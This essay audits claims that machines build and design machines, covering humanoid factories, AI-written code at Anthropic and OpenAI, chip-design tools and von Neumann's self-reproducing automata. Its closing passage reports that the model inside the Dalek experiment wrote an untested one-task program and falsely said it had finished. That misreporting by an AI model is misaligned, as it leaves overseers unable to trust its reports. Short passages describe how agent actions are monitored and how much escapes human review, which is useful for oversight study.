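Actual sales are far below capacity. UBTech sold 921 full-size humanoids in the first half of 2026, a number the Liuzhou line could make in 154 hours at its design rate. Gasgoo also reports that UBTech sold 16,123 humanoids in total in the same period, which must include many small models that market researchers leave out. Global Times' *PrimeBOT's 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line* reports that one research firm ranked UBTech's rival AgiBot first in the world, with about 8,400 units, or 44% of the market.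 UBTech's target is also below its capacity. A Taiwanese report, 聯合新聞網's *陸人形機器人加速商業落地 整機出口將翻倍增長*, gives the target as more than 10,000 industrial robots over 2026 and 2027 combined.

### Fanuc, where arms have long helped to make arms

FANUC announced its robot-making plant in 1980. By 2003, robots at the company were building about 50 robots per 24-hour shift and could run unsupervised for up to 30 days, according to *Fade to Black*, an article in the magazine *Business 2.0*. A FANUC vice-president said the company turned off the heating and air conditioning as well as the lights.

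FANUC's claim of a month of unsupervised production is stronger than UBTech's claim as evidence of how much factory-floor work machines do. At 50 robots a day, thirty days would produce 1,500 robots. But people still have to stock the line with parts beforehand, then take away the products and repair whatever has failed. FANUC still uses its own robots in production, and in 2023 it announced that it had made its millionth robot. It makes its own motors and controllers, but it has long bought precision gears for the joints from specialists such as Nabtesco. Its engineers design the arms, and its customers use them to make cars and electronics rather than more arms.

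Robotic arms already help to make robotic arms, but this does not appear to have started a self-driven expansion. At its recent pace, world output of arms takes about eight years to double. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), written for the research institute Epoch AI, compared five kinds of robot and found that output of arms grew the slowest. This doesn't prove that the factories couldn't expand faster, since a company makes only as many arms as it can sell, but it suggests that people's orders still determine how fast production grows.

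### What ten million humanoids a year would take

In a study published in April 2026, Denain and Rivière examine how fast production could grow if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. They largely set aside robots building robots and assume that human engineers, managers and factory workers run everything, so the study is best used as a measure of the work that machines would have to take over.

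| Type of robot | Estimated output in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 trend |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 98 months |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 42 months |
| Drones | 16 million | 33 months |

Denain and Rivière warn against relying on the humanoid trend because it starts from a very small base and most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing. Their 2025 estimate holds up reasonably well. Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* cites 14,400 humanoids shipped by Chinese producers that year, about 80% of the world total, which implies some 18,000 worldwide. China expects to make more than 100,000 in 2026. The market shares reported for AgiBot imply that worldwide shipments were only about 19,000 to 23,000 in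 the first half, so reaching 100,000 would require a far larger second half. Cheap consumer models may supply part of the increase. The Chinese company PrimeBOT said in November that it had gone from 5,000 robots to 10,000 in two weeks. None of these figures shows whether people or machines built the robots.

Most components would not limit humanoid production. The main exception is the precision reducer, a set of gears between a motor and a joint that trades speed for turning force. Denain and Rivière calculate the limit by dividing world supply by the number each robot needs. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and their typical humanoid uses six. It also makes about 2 million cycloidal reducers, and the humanoid uses four. Each supply would be enough for 500,000 humanoids a year, about 30 times the output of 2025, if every reducer went into a humanoid. Torque sensors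 and high-resolution encoders, which measure force and position, would become the limit at 1.25 million humanoids a year, and servo motors at about 4.5 million.

These limits can change. Reducers need micrometre tolerances but no clean rooms, and Denain and Rivière think it reasonable to expect output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030. Very dexterous hands would tighten the limits, since they might triple the number of reducers in each robot. It matters for the audit that the shortage is in components, because more assembly robots would not relieve it unless some of them could make gears.

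New factories also take time to build. Denain and Rivière put the minimum at 6 to 9 months in China, where 10 to 12 is more usual, and at two years or more in most Western countries. Converting an existing car plant can take 6 to 10 months. In a post quoted in NDTV's *One Robot Every 10 Minutes*, UBTech claims to have gone "from 1,000 to 10,000 units" in under nine months, which is within the Chinese range. Given UBTech's sales, those figures must refer to capacity.

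Denain and Rivière estimate what it would take to make ten million humanoids a year, starting from a US factory where Agility Robotics hopes to make 10,000 a year in 70,000 square feet. They assume the factory will reach 60% of that, or about 0.09 robots per square foot a year, close to the figure for car plants. At that rate, UBTech's Liuzhou factory could make about 13,600 a year, so its planned capacity is plausible for its size. Making ten million a year would require about 110 million square feet, roughly 20 factories as large as Tesla's in Texas. Denain and Rivière estimate that building the factories would take 40,000 workers and running them would take another 40,000 to 120,000.

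The estimate of 120,000 people to run the factories looks low. Agility plans for 500 staff in its 70,000 square feet, and at that density 110 million square feet would need nearly 790,000 people. Denain and Rivière acknowledge that this comparison gives a higher number, but expect economies of scale to reduce it. Reaching their estimate would take about 85% fewer staff per square foot than Agility plans. These figures all leave out the people who mine the metals and make the components.

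Robots that build robots are expected to shorten the timelines eventually, but only after the first few waves of production have put many capable machines to work. Until then, people have to build and staff the factories.

### Robots that take parts from other robots

Factories provide less evidence about repair than about any other stage, but laboratory work on it has begun. In 2025 Philippe Wyder, Hod Lipson and colleagues at Columbia University published *Robot metabolism* in *Science Advances*. Lipson had earlier led the laboratory behind the self-copying Cornell cubes. The paper describes machines that grow and heal by absorbing material, as animals do when they eat. To call this a metabolism, the team required that physical help come only from robots of the same kind and that only energy and robot parts come from outside.

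The basic part is a motorised bar called a Truss Link, which can lengthen and shorten. Magnetic connectors at its ends let it join other bars at many angles. A single bar can do little more than crawl. In the experiments, separate bars crawled together and joined into flat shapes such as triangles and three-pointed stars. Larger flat structures then raised themselves into three-dimensional ones. A tetrahedral robot picked up an extra bar and used it like a walking stick, which made it more than 66.5% faster downhill. A robot could also drop a dead bar and replace it with a working one.

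These robots went further than the Cornell cubes in one respect, because they changed their own bodies and became faster, while the cubes copied a fixed design. Of the seven stages, they did some assembly and some repair. They made no components, since people had manufactured every bar, with its motors, battery and electronics. A population of such robots could keep going by taking parts from failed robots, but it would have fewer working bars each time one failed beyond repair.

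Industrial robots are moving towards replaceable parts too. UBTech claims that quick-release arms and tools on the Walker S3 cut repair time by 76%. The Vietnamese article *Robot hình người Walker S3 thay pin trong 30 giây* notes that nobody has independently verified the company's figures. Faster repair would count as self-repair only if another robot diagnosed the fault, swapped the arm and mended the broken one, instead of sending it to a workshop run by people.

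### Signs of an inflated claim

Hidden remote operation is the hardest to spot on video, because a robot moves the same way whether software or a person in another room controls it. At a Tesla event in October 2024, Optimus humanoids mixed with the guests and served drinks, and Bloomberg later reported that people had helped control them remotely. Remote work counts towards the human share as much as work on the factory floor. An auditor should ask how many operators are on duty for each robot, how often they step in, and whether the line keeps running when the connection to them is cut. *Trung Quốc xây nhà máy 10.000 robot mỗi năm*, another Vietnamese article, notes that UBTech has not fully published figures for its robots' human intervention, continuous running time or maintenance costs.

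A staged demonstration can mislead even if it is entirely autonomous, because the company chooses the task and the setting and shows its best attempt. The same article reports that a research system UBTech developed for unloading goods succeeded 75% of the time in the laboratory. It would be easy to film one success, but if each attempt were independent, the chance of ten in a row would be under 6%, and somebody would have to deal with the failures. The system at Liuzhou may be a different one, which is a reason to ask for the plant's own records, covering whole weeks and including stoppages.

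The Liuzhou coverage went wrong mostly by counting transport as manufacture. *每10分钟机器人自己造个机器人！全球首个万台级产能人形机器人超级智慧工厂投产* (红星新闻, 2026) claims that robots make a robot "by themselves" every ten minutes. Those robots move boxes and materials. A factory would stop without this work, but driverless carts do much of it at Foshan, and nobody would call them builders. To support a stronger claim, UBTech would have to name the joints, cables and motors its robots fit, and report how many robots the line finishes when no people are working on it.

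## Checking how much of the design machines do

The robots at Liuzhou carry boxes on a line that people designed. The division of work is almost the reverse at the companies that develop the largest AI models, where AI systems do much of the design and people and their suppliers provide the hardware. The AI company Anthropic reported in its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025.

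Anthropic says that people still choose the goals and that it has not reached the point where Claude could design its own successor. It does not claim that Claude now does 80% of the work of designing the next Claude, though readers could easily conclude this.

### Six kinds of design work

Suppose a laboratory wants its next model to find more of the errors in long documents. Somebody has to choose that goal over others. Somebody has to propose a way of reaching it, such as a new kind of training exercise, and write the code that produces the exercises and trains a model on them. Somebody has to run a trial on a small model and, if the results show a gain, judge whether it is real and likely to hold up in a much larger model. Once the large model exists, somebody approves its release. The steps are the same for a robot or a chip, except that drawings and circuit descriptions replace much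 of the code.

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides the work much more finely, into over sixty tasks under the headings decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. O\*NET is a database of about 1,000 American jobs that economists use to track automation. Its entry for computer research scientists starts with analysing problems "to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which could describe almost anything they do. Epoch AI wanted a better list because forecasters tend to extrapolate whatever is easiest to measure, such as lines of code, rather than work that is harder to measure, such as choosing a goal.

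Epoch AI's list has no separate heading for approving a release. Approval is worth checking on its own because whoever can reject a finished model can stop a generation, even after machines have done everything else.

### What 80% of the code amounts to

Anthropic's figure covers lines of production code that the company can trace to Claude. Its leaders have given a higher estimate, 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. The lower figure probably understates Claude's share relative to people's, because the tracing is incomplete and other software automatically generates some of the remaining lines.

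But a share that high doesn't show that people write less code now. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If people wrote all the code in 2024 and have written the same amount since, they would now write one-eighth of the total and Claude would write the other 87.5%. Some people clearly do write less, including an employee who told colleagues about having written no code for about five months. We can't tell from the percentage alone how much of Claude's code replaced code a person would have written and how much nobody would have written otherwise.

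Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in the company's programming interface by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years. This is impressive maintenance, but it contributes little to the design of a new model.

Even code that does serve research can only speed it up so far. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, examined the eightfold increase in a post on the forum LessWrong. One case he considers is that everything other than coding is a strict bottleneck, meaning that each piece of research needs a fixed amount of both. If coding took up a share *c* of a researcher's time and is now *s* times faster, output rises by a factor of

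1 ÷ ((1 − *c*) + *c*/*s*)

However large *s* becomes, this can't exceed 1/(1 − *c*), the same limit that applies to labour in a factory. A researcher who spent half the week coding could at most double their output, and would then need only twice as much code. Output could increase eightfold only if coding had taken up at least seven-eighths of the week.

So either the other work became faster too, or much of the extra code was not code the research needed in order to proceed, and probably both are true. One commenter under the post reports that writing code with less effort lets their team test more product ideas, but that the team finds good ones about as often as before. Kwa says that others at METR disagree with his assumptions, and the strict bottleneck is an extreme case. Anthropic grants that the eightfold figure "is almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. It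 also reports that human review has become a bottleneck, because Claude produces more code than people can read.

### From running experiments to choosing them

Claude's best results come from experiments in which somebody else has set the goal. Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

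The 52-fold speedup depends heavily on how slow the starting code was, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speedup of real training. Comparing the models with each other and with a person is more reliable, since all of them did the same task. The task suits a machine so well because every attempt can be scored with a clock and a list of checks.

Anthropic also tried something less tightly specified. It asked a group of Claude agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, to find out how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. There was still a score. The floor was the performance of the weak supervisor alone, and the ceiling was that of the strong model after training on correct answers. The score is the part of this gap that a method recovers:

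(result − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

If the floor is 60 points and the ceiling is 80, for example, a method that scores 70 recovers half the gap. Two researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. They proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with each other.

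This is Anthropic's strongest published evidence that machines can propose ideas as well as carry them out. It has two large limits, which the company states. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the winning method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. The second limit matters more for a lineage, because a new idea contributes nothing to the next generation until it works in the model people intend to build.

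Another of Anthropic's tests covers single decisions. In real research sessions from January to March 2026, the company found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed various Claude models the work up to each moment and asked for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, then compared the model's suggestion with what the researcher had done. Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, won 51% of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64%.

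The researcher had done badly at all of these moments. At another 127 moments, where the researcher's next move was already strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. Given win rates of 64% in the first group and 20% in the second, Claude would beat the researcher overall only if more than about two-thirds of all decisions were wrong turns. The test does show improvement from one model to the next, which is what Anthropic uses it for, but it gives no reason to hand the decisions over to the models.

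### What it means to lead 26% of the research

On 17 September 2026 Anthropic published a measurement that covers far more than code. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduces the R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of Anthropic's AI research and development Claude performs. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI's list of tasks. Each level describes how a person and a machine divide the work on a task. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives the main results.

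| Level | How the work divides | Share of Anthropic's AI R&D, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 5, autonomous | AI works end to end with little or no human involvement | None |
| 4, leads | AI completes most of the task from a high-level request; a person supervises, corrects and approves | 26% |
| 3, collaborates | AI does large parts under close direction; a person makes the decisions and joins the parts together | More than 64% |
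| 0 to 2 | AI is absent, marginal or assisting | Less than 10% |

Anthropic reported the 26% and a total of over 90% for levels 3 and 4 together. The other shares are calculated from these by subtraction. In February, the share at level 4 was below 1%.

The word "leads" overstates the AI's role at level 4, where by definition a person still supervises the task, corrects its course and approves the output. Even if the index reached 100% at this level, people would still take part in every task in the company's research. The relevant figure for machine evolution is the share of work at level 5, and Anthropic found no work at that level in any area it measured.

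The jump from 1% to 26% in six months also needs careful interpretation, because a task counts towards the 26% only once it reaches level 4. If many tasks were already close to level 4 in February, a modest improvement could have moved many of them up at once. Claude could also improve greatly at a task without leaving level 3. The figure would be easier to interpret with the spread of ratings on either side of the threshold.

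A bigger weakness is that Anthropic's own models made the ratings. They worked from Slack messages and other internal records, which may miss what staff settled in conversation. Epoch AI calls its scale "quite subjective" even when people apply it. A model that overlooks a human correction, or accepts an agent's account of its own success without checking, would rate the task a level too high. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. People could measure the error by rating a random sample of the same tasks without seeing the model's ratings.

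Claude was also the judge in the test of research decisions and in Anthropic's estimate that Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76%. These measurements could share the same bias, so they support one another less than independent measurements would.

Supervision is partly automatic. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. A monitoring system checks every action before it takes effect, and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month. A second system flags roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week for further automated review, and passes about 50 of them to people. Individual researchers also supervise their own agents, so people look at more than those 50 cases. But at this scale people cannot be checking most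 of what the agents do, so "a person supervises" must often mean that a person sees only the outcome.

### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern" by that month. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI made the measurements itself. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* presents the announcement as progress towards AI that improves itself, a more ambitious goal than the intern.

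Of the six kinds of design work, the intern handles writing code and running experiments. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. The company expects this balance to change and aims to have a fuller automated researcher by March 2028.

Agents nevertheless do a great deal of work at OpenAI. In mid-August they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday worked by people in the research organisation, or about three-quarters of the combined hours. Before June they had run for fewer hours than people worked. The median researcher by usage used more than $600 worth of agent time a day at the prices that outside customers pay, and the heaviest tenth used over $7,000 worth. But an hour of an agent's running time is not equivalent to an hour of a researcher's, because some of it goes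 on failed attempts, and several agents may be working on a problem that one experienced person would have solved quickly or left alone.

OpenAI also sorted the agents' output into Epoch AI's categories. Every category grew between January and August, including code for research and infrastructure, which was already the largest in January. Technical help and the monitoring of runs grew notably. Attendance fell at sessions that several teams held to help colleagues with their experiments, and one team ended its sessions so it could work on other improvements. High-level planning remained a very small share of the output. That share understates any influence the agents have on planning, because a decision to abandon a project may take one sentence while the project's code takes thousands of lines. But it is consistent with OpenAI's statement that people set the priorities.

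According to the post, over the previous six months people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Tasks therefore count as successful even when the agent had help. If agents completed a hypothetical 70% of such tasks, they would have completed fewer than 35% without help. These tasks are also shorter than the multi-day ones in the definition of an intern, and OpenAI notes that agents need more steering as tasks become more complex.

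An intervention might be a brief hint or a complete change of plan. Agents could manage without researchers who step in mainly to save time, though more slowly, but the work depends on researchers when they step in because an agent has misunderstood the question. OpenAI's figure doesn't separate these cases, so it shows that people usually helped with the longer tasks but not how often the agents needed that help.

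### How much faster research has become

If machines were doing most of the design, the whole process should have become much faster. Anthropic's figures get smaller the closer they come to measuring that speedup. Engineers merged eight times as much code. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as with no AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because developers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research and had already found an earlier staff survey to be weak evidence. It concluded that the company had not adequately supported its case.

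According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said in its August 2026 Risk Report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. The company's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety and capability report released with the model in September, also found no sustained doubling of the pace due to AI.

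A finding that looks like a contradiction came out in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). METR had unusually deep access to the company for the analysis.

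Both findings can be true because they use different baselines. METR compares research speed with the previous year's, and a company can speed up over a year by buying more chips and hiring more people. Anthropic compares it with how fast the same company would be at the same moment without AI. Suppose that chips and staff alone would have made research 1.5 times as fast as a year before. AI would then account for the rest of the doubling, a factor of 2 ÷ 1.5, or about 1.33. But AI was already helping in 2025. If it had made research 1.2 times as fast by then, its total contribution would now be 1.2 × 1.33, or 1.6, which is less than a doubling. The 1.5 and 1.2 are invented, and other values would give a total above two. Readers need to know the baseline for a claim that research has "doubled in speed" before they can tell how much of the increase to credit to AI.

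METR's review is credible and the best outside check on any laboratory so far, but readers have little means of verifying its conclusions themselves. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers speed up. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions freely, and it lists the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. It also says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations remain very uncertain.

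### Machines that help to design chips

AI models run on chips, and machines have helped design chips for longer than they have written the models' code. One of the slower jobs in chip design is placement, which means deciding where each block of circuitry should go. Longer wires add delay and use more power, and crowded wires may not fit. In a 2021 *Nature* paper, Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google described a system, later named AlphaChip, that learns placement as if it were a game. It places one block at a time and scores higher for shorter wires and less crowding. Practice on earlier chips improves its layouts for new ones.

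Google has used AlphaChip for several generations of its TPUs, the chips on which it trains its AI models. Researchers dispute how much better it is than other methods. In 2023 Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, reported that older techniques often matched or beat it. Google's team objected that Kahng's group had not first trained it on earlier chips. Either way, AlphaChip did part of one stage of the design. Engineers had already decided what the chip should do, which blocks it needed and what counted as a good layout.

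AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, can change the circuit itself. A language model writes variants of a program, an automatic test scores them, and the model builds further variants from the best ones. Google used it on an arithmetic circuit for a forthcoming TPU, where it proposed removing unneeded bits, and engineers verified the change before accepting it. AlphaEvolve also made one calculation in training Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. Judging such an improvement therefore requires knowing whether the percentage refers to one step or the whole process.

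Neither system fully automated chip design. Engineers define the problem and how to score answers, and both systems search for better ones. Claude also does its best research on problems of this kind. Goldie and Mirhoseini want to go much further, and founded Ricursive Intelligence to automate the design of AI chips. Investors valued the company at $4 billion in January 2026. That valuation reflects investors' hopes, but an audit of how much of the design machines do would need a finished chip and a record of who or what made the design decisions.

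### One model generation, stage by stage

This audit uses as its example a Claude model that Anthropic developed in the summer of 2026. Anthropic has not published a log of who did what for any single model, so the audit has to combine Anthropic's company-wide figures with what OpenAI reports about similar work.

| Stage | What machines do | What people do | Without people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing goals | Little high-level planning, on OpenAI's figures | Set priorities and choose problems | Stops |
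| Proposing ideas | Suggest next steps; design whole experiments for a set problem | Choose the problem and often the score | Continues within problems already set |
| Writing code | Write over 80% of merged lines | Direct and review it | Continues until changes need human review |
| Running experiments | Start, watch and repair runs | Step in, often on longer tasks | Continues until a fault defeats the agents |
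| Judging results | Review code and score attempts | Decide which results to trust and pursue | Continues only where a score exists |
| Approving release | Carry out some of the tests | Make the decision | Stops |

The last column is an inference, since no laboratory has reported testing what happens without its researchers. It is still more informative than a single percentage. Machines do most of the work in two of the stages, writing code and running experiments, which also produce the most text and take the most hours. Counting lines, tokens or running time would therefore make the machines' share of this generation look overwhelming, though their share of the decisions that shaped the model would be much smaller.

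Judging results is the hardest stage to score. Anthropic's automatic reviewer now reads every proposed change to the code. In a retrospective test, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website for Claude. That is valuable because engineers had missed all of them, but the reviewer would still have let about two-thirds through. Some of the people who still "review" code may be doing little more than agreeing with the machine. If so, the human share of the work is already smaller than an organisation chart would suggest. An auditor could check this by asking how often human reviewers reject a change that the machine has passed, and what happened to the model when they did.

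The first stage is clearer. If the researchers had left halfway through the summer, the agents could have gone on tuning code and testing ideas for their existing goals as long as the chips ran. They might even have finished a usable model, but it would have been the one people had decided to build before they left, and nobody would have set the goals for the next one.

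## Checking whether designs are inherited and can change

A car factory is much more complicated than a car. In ordinary manufacturing, the maker is nearly always more complex than what it makes. A lineage that reproduced this way could not last long, because each generation would be simpler than the one before. In his 1948 lecture *General and Logical Theory of Automata*, von Neumann explained why this decline seems unavoidable. A machine that can build another must contain a complete description of it, along with whatever reads the description and does the building. The builder therefore seems to need everything in the product and more.

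Living things have offspring as complex as themselves, and over long periods some have had far more complex descendants. Von Neumann worked out how a machine could do the same, and his answer shows what to look for in a real lineage.

### How a machine can build its equal

He started from Alan Turing's work on computing. Turing had shown in the 1930s that a single computing machine can do the work of any other, even a larger one, if it receives a description of that machine. Turing's machines only print symbols, so von Neumann imagined one that puts parts together. It sits in a reservoir where about a dozen kinds of simple part float around in large numbers. The complete machine consists of:

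- A, a constructor, which builds whatever a description specifies
- B, a copier, which duplicates a description without interpreting it
- C, a controller, which runs A and B in the right order
- a description of A + B + C, made of the same parts as everything else

To reproduce, C first has A read the description and build the machine it specifies, which is a second A + B + C. This new machine lacks only a description. C then has B copy the description, puts the copy into the new machine and releases the machine, which can now reproduce in the same way.

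The machine has to both read the description and copy it. If it only copied the description, it would produce more descriptions but no more machines. If it only read the description, the description would have to describe itself as well as A + B + C. Suppose describing A + B + C takes 1,000 symbols, and describing each symbol of the description takes at least one more symbol. The total length *L* would then have to satisfy *L* ≥ 1,000 + *L*, which is impossible for any finite length. Copying avoids this because B can copy the symbols without interpreting them. Von Neumann added that the procedure is not circular, since A + B + C exists before anybody writes its description, and inserting the description does not alter A + B + C.

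This also explains how A can build a machine larger and more complex than itself. The extra complexity comes from a longer description, while A stays the same.

Freitas and Merkle match the four parts to those of a living cell. Ribosomes, which build proteins, do much of the constructor's work. The enzyme DNA polymerase copies the description, and molecules that switch genes on and off act as the controller. Rocha (2025), in *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, notes that von Neumann proposed his scheme after a 1944 experiment had identified DNA as the carrier of heredity, but before anyone knew its structure. The match is not exact. Von Neumann thought that a gene probably contains only general cues, not a complete description of what it helps to build.

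### Which changes last

Suppose the machine also contains a further device, D, which plays no part in reproduction. It might make a useful product or give the machine a new ability. The description now covers A + B + C + D. If one passage of it changes, so that it specifies D′ instead of D, one round of reproduction looks like this:

(A + B + C + D) with a description of (A + B + C + **D′**) → (A + B + C + **D′**) with a description of (A + B + C + **D′**)

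The parent keeps the old device, but its child has the new one and carries the altered description, so the grandchildren will have the new device too. The machines can still reproduce because the change didn't affect A, B or C. Von Neumann expected most accidental changes to be lethal, and a change to the passage describing A would probably leave the child unable to build anything.

Now suppose that somebody alters the device itself and leaves the description as it was:

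(A + B + C + **D′**) with a description of (A + B + C + D) → (A + B + C + D) with a description of (A + B + C + D)

Rocha points out that offspring inherit only changes to the description. A machine can wear in, learn or receive a better tool, but its child will go back to the old design unless something records the change in the description the constructor reads.

Rocha also thinks that the rules A uses to interpret the symbols should hardly change. If "lion" started to mean "chair", every sentence about lions would go wrong at once. He thinks this is probably why the genetic code barely varies between species, and he expects the same of machines that evolve in von Neumann's way. His argument is convincing for accidental changes, but engineers can change a code and rewrite everything that uses it in one step, as a firm does when it moves its drawings to a new file format. A lineage that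 designs its own successors could in principle do this too.

### The complexity threshold

Von Neumann concluded that a machine must reach a minimum level of complexity before it can reproduce itself or build something more complex, and that machines below that level can produce only simpler ones.

He did not say how high the level is. The one version he designed in detail was a pattern on a grid of squares, each in one of 29 states. *From Idea to Reality*, a chapter of Taylor and Dorin's history, cites a 1950s estimate that the machine and its description would fill about 200,000 squares. No computer of the time could run it, and the first implementation, somewhat simplified, appeared only in 1995. Simpler designs may well exist, so the level might be lower than this one suggests.

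A growing crystal reproduces in a sense, because it keeps adding the same pattern, and it is far simpler than von Neumann's machine. But it does not become more complex, so it falls below the threshold. In his 1949 lectures, published after his death in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, von Neumann set crystals aside and asked for reproduction that also allows heritable mutations. According to Rocha, he thought replication by itself was trivial and knew that his scheme was not the simplest way to achieve it. Taylor and Dorin add in their chapter that he saw reproduction and evolution as ways to produce machines complex enough to solve difficult practical problems.

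A machine can therefore copy itself without having crossed the threshold. One that has crossed it may still never improve, because the threshold only makes an increase in complexity possible. The theory also leaves out energy and self-maintenance. It explains how a lineage could pass on designs if it had a steady supply of parts and nothing outside damaged it.

### What "universal" leaves out

Von Neumann's constructor is universal, meaning that it can build any machine made from a given set of parts. This alone doesn't guarantee that it can build itself. Barry McMullin, an artificial life researcher quoted by Freitas and Merkle, cautions that what counts as universal depends on which machines one has in mind, so it takes work to make sure that the constructor is one of them. A printer that can make any plastic shape is universal for plastic shapes, but it can't make another printer if it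 has a steel motor. McMullin says that von Neumann avoided the difficulty by considering only machines that stay inactive until they are complete. A company's claim that its robots can build anything covers self-replication only if "anything" includes the robots and their tools.

McMullin also calls universality "absurdly overkill" for replication. A machine that can build only one thing will replicate if that one thing is itself. But it could not evolve, because it could not build a changed version even if its description specified one. An evolving lineage needs something in between, a constructor that can build itself and a reasonable range of variants.

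### Finding the description in a real case

In practice, the description is whatever it is that the builders read to make the next generation and that someone or something copies for later generations. The table matches von Neumann's parts to those of a robot factory and an AI model. It treats copying a model and training its successor as separate cases because they use different descriptions. A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it behaves.

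| Part | Robot factory | Copying an AI model | Training a successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | Drawings, parts lists, machine programs | Weights and the software that runs them | Training code, data and recipe |
| Constructor | Machine tools, robot arms, workers | A computer that loads the files | Training software running on chips |
| Copier | The firm's document system | Ordinary file copying | Code and data storage |
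| Controller | Managers and scheduling software | A person or a script | Staff and agents who start and watch the runs |

A humanoid robot leaves the factory with the software that runs its body, but ordinarily without the drawings of that body or the programs of the line that built it, which stay with the manufacturer. Machines could still evolve if a whole population shared one archive of designs, much as an ant colony relies on a few of its members to breed. The archive would have to cover the machine tools as well as the robots, and the machines would have to be able to read, copy and amend it. Part of a factory's description may not be on file. If a technician has learned to route a cable so that it doesn't chafe, and nobody has written this down, that part of the design passes from person to person.

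Suppose a robot arm drills holes one millimetre off target. If a maintenance program fixes this by recalibrating that arm, the next arm built from the same drawings may have the same fault. If the program instead corrects the drawings or the standard settings, every later arm will inherit the correction. The factory works better right away in both cases, so we can't tell from its immediate output whether the correction is heritable.

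Whether a change to an AI model is inherited depends on how the laboratory makes the next model. If extra training teaches a model a skill by altering its weights, a successor that starts from those weights will inherit the skill, perhaps imperfectly. A successor trained from scratch will not, unless the laboratory adds the skill to the training data or recipe, for example by training the successor on the older model's answers. Changes to code are easier to trace. When Claude improves a training program and Anthropic merges the change, the improvement stays in the codebase and can affect every model the company trains with that program. But most merged code doesn't affect later models in this way. The method that Claude agents found for supervising stronger models did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells, and recording it would not by itself make it part of a successor.

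The most useful test is to follow one change from parent to grandchild. A parent can add an improvement to its child during assembly without altering the description that the child will pass on. The child then appears to have inherited the improvement, but its own offspring will lack it. An auditor should therefore pick a specific change, confirm that the child has it, let the child reproduce without help from the parent, and check whether the grandchild has it too. If engineers have to restore the change in each generation, they are doing the copying for the machines.

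### Dalek, a software machine that passes on its own repairs

*Dalek* (Xie, 2026), a single-author preprint from September, describes an experiment that meets this test in software. Dalek is a version of von Neumann's machine whose parts are small programs that exchange text messages. One group of programs acts as the constructor, copier and controller. Another stores the description, a text that includes the source code of all the machine's lasting parts. A third group takes the place of the device D and contains a large language model, which writes new programs, and a checker, which tests them. The machine logs every message between programs and every change to its make-up. A Linux computer provides the processing, storage and networking.

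In one run, Xie asked the machine to write "hello" into a file and read it back. The machine had no tool for handling files, so the language model wrote one. Its first two versions failed their tests, and the third passed. The machine installed the tool, added it to the description and used it to finish the task. The whole process took about ninety seconds. When the machine reproduced, its offspring had an identical copy of the tool because the tool was in the description, but did not have the file, which was only something the parent had made.

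This was the second attempt. In the first, the model wrote a program that could do only that one task, never ran it, and reported that it had finished. Xie then changed the model's instructions so that it would write general tools and use them. The instructions also named the missing tool, so the model had a strong hint about what to build.

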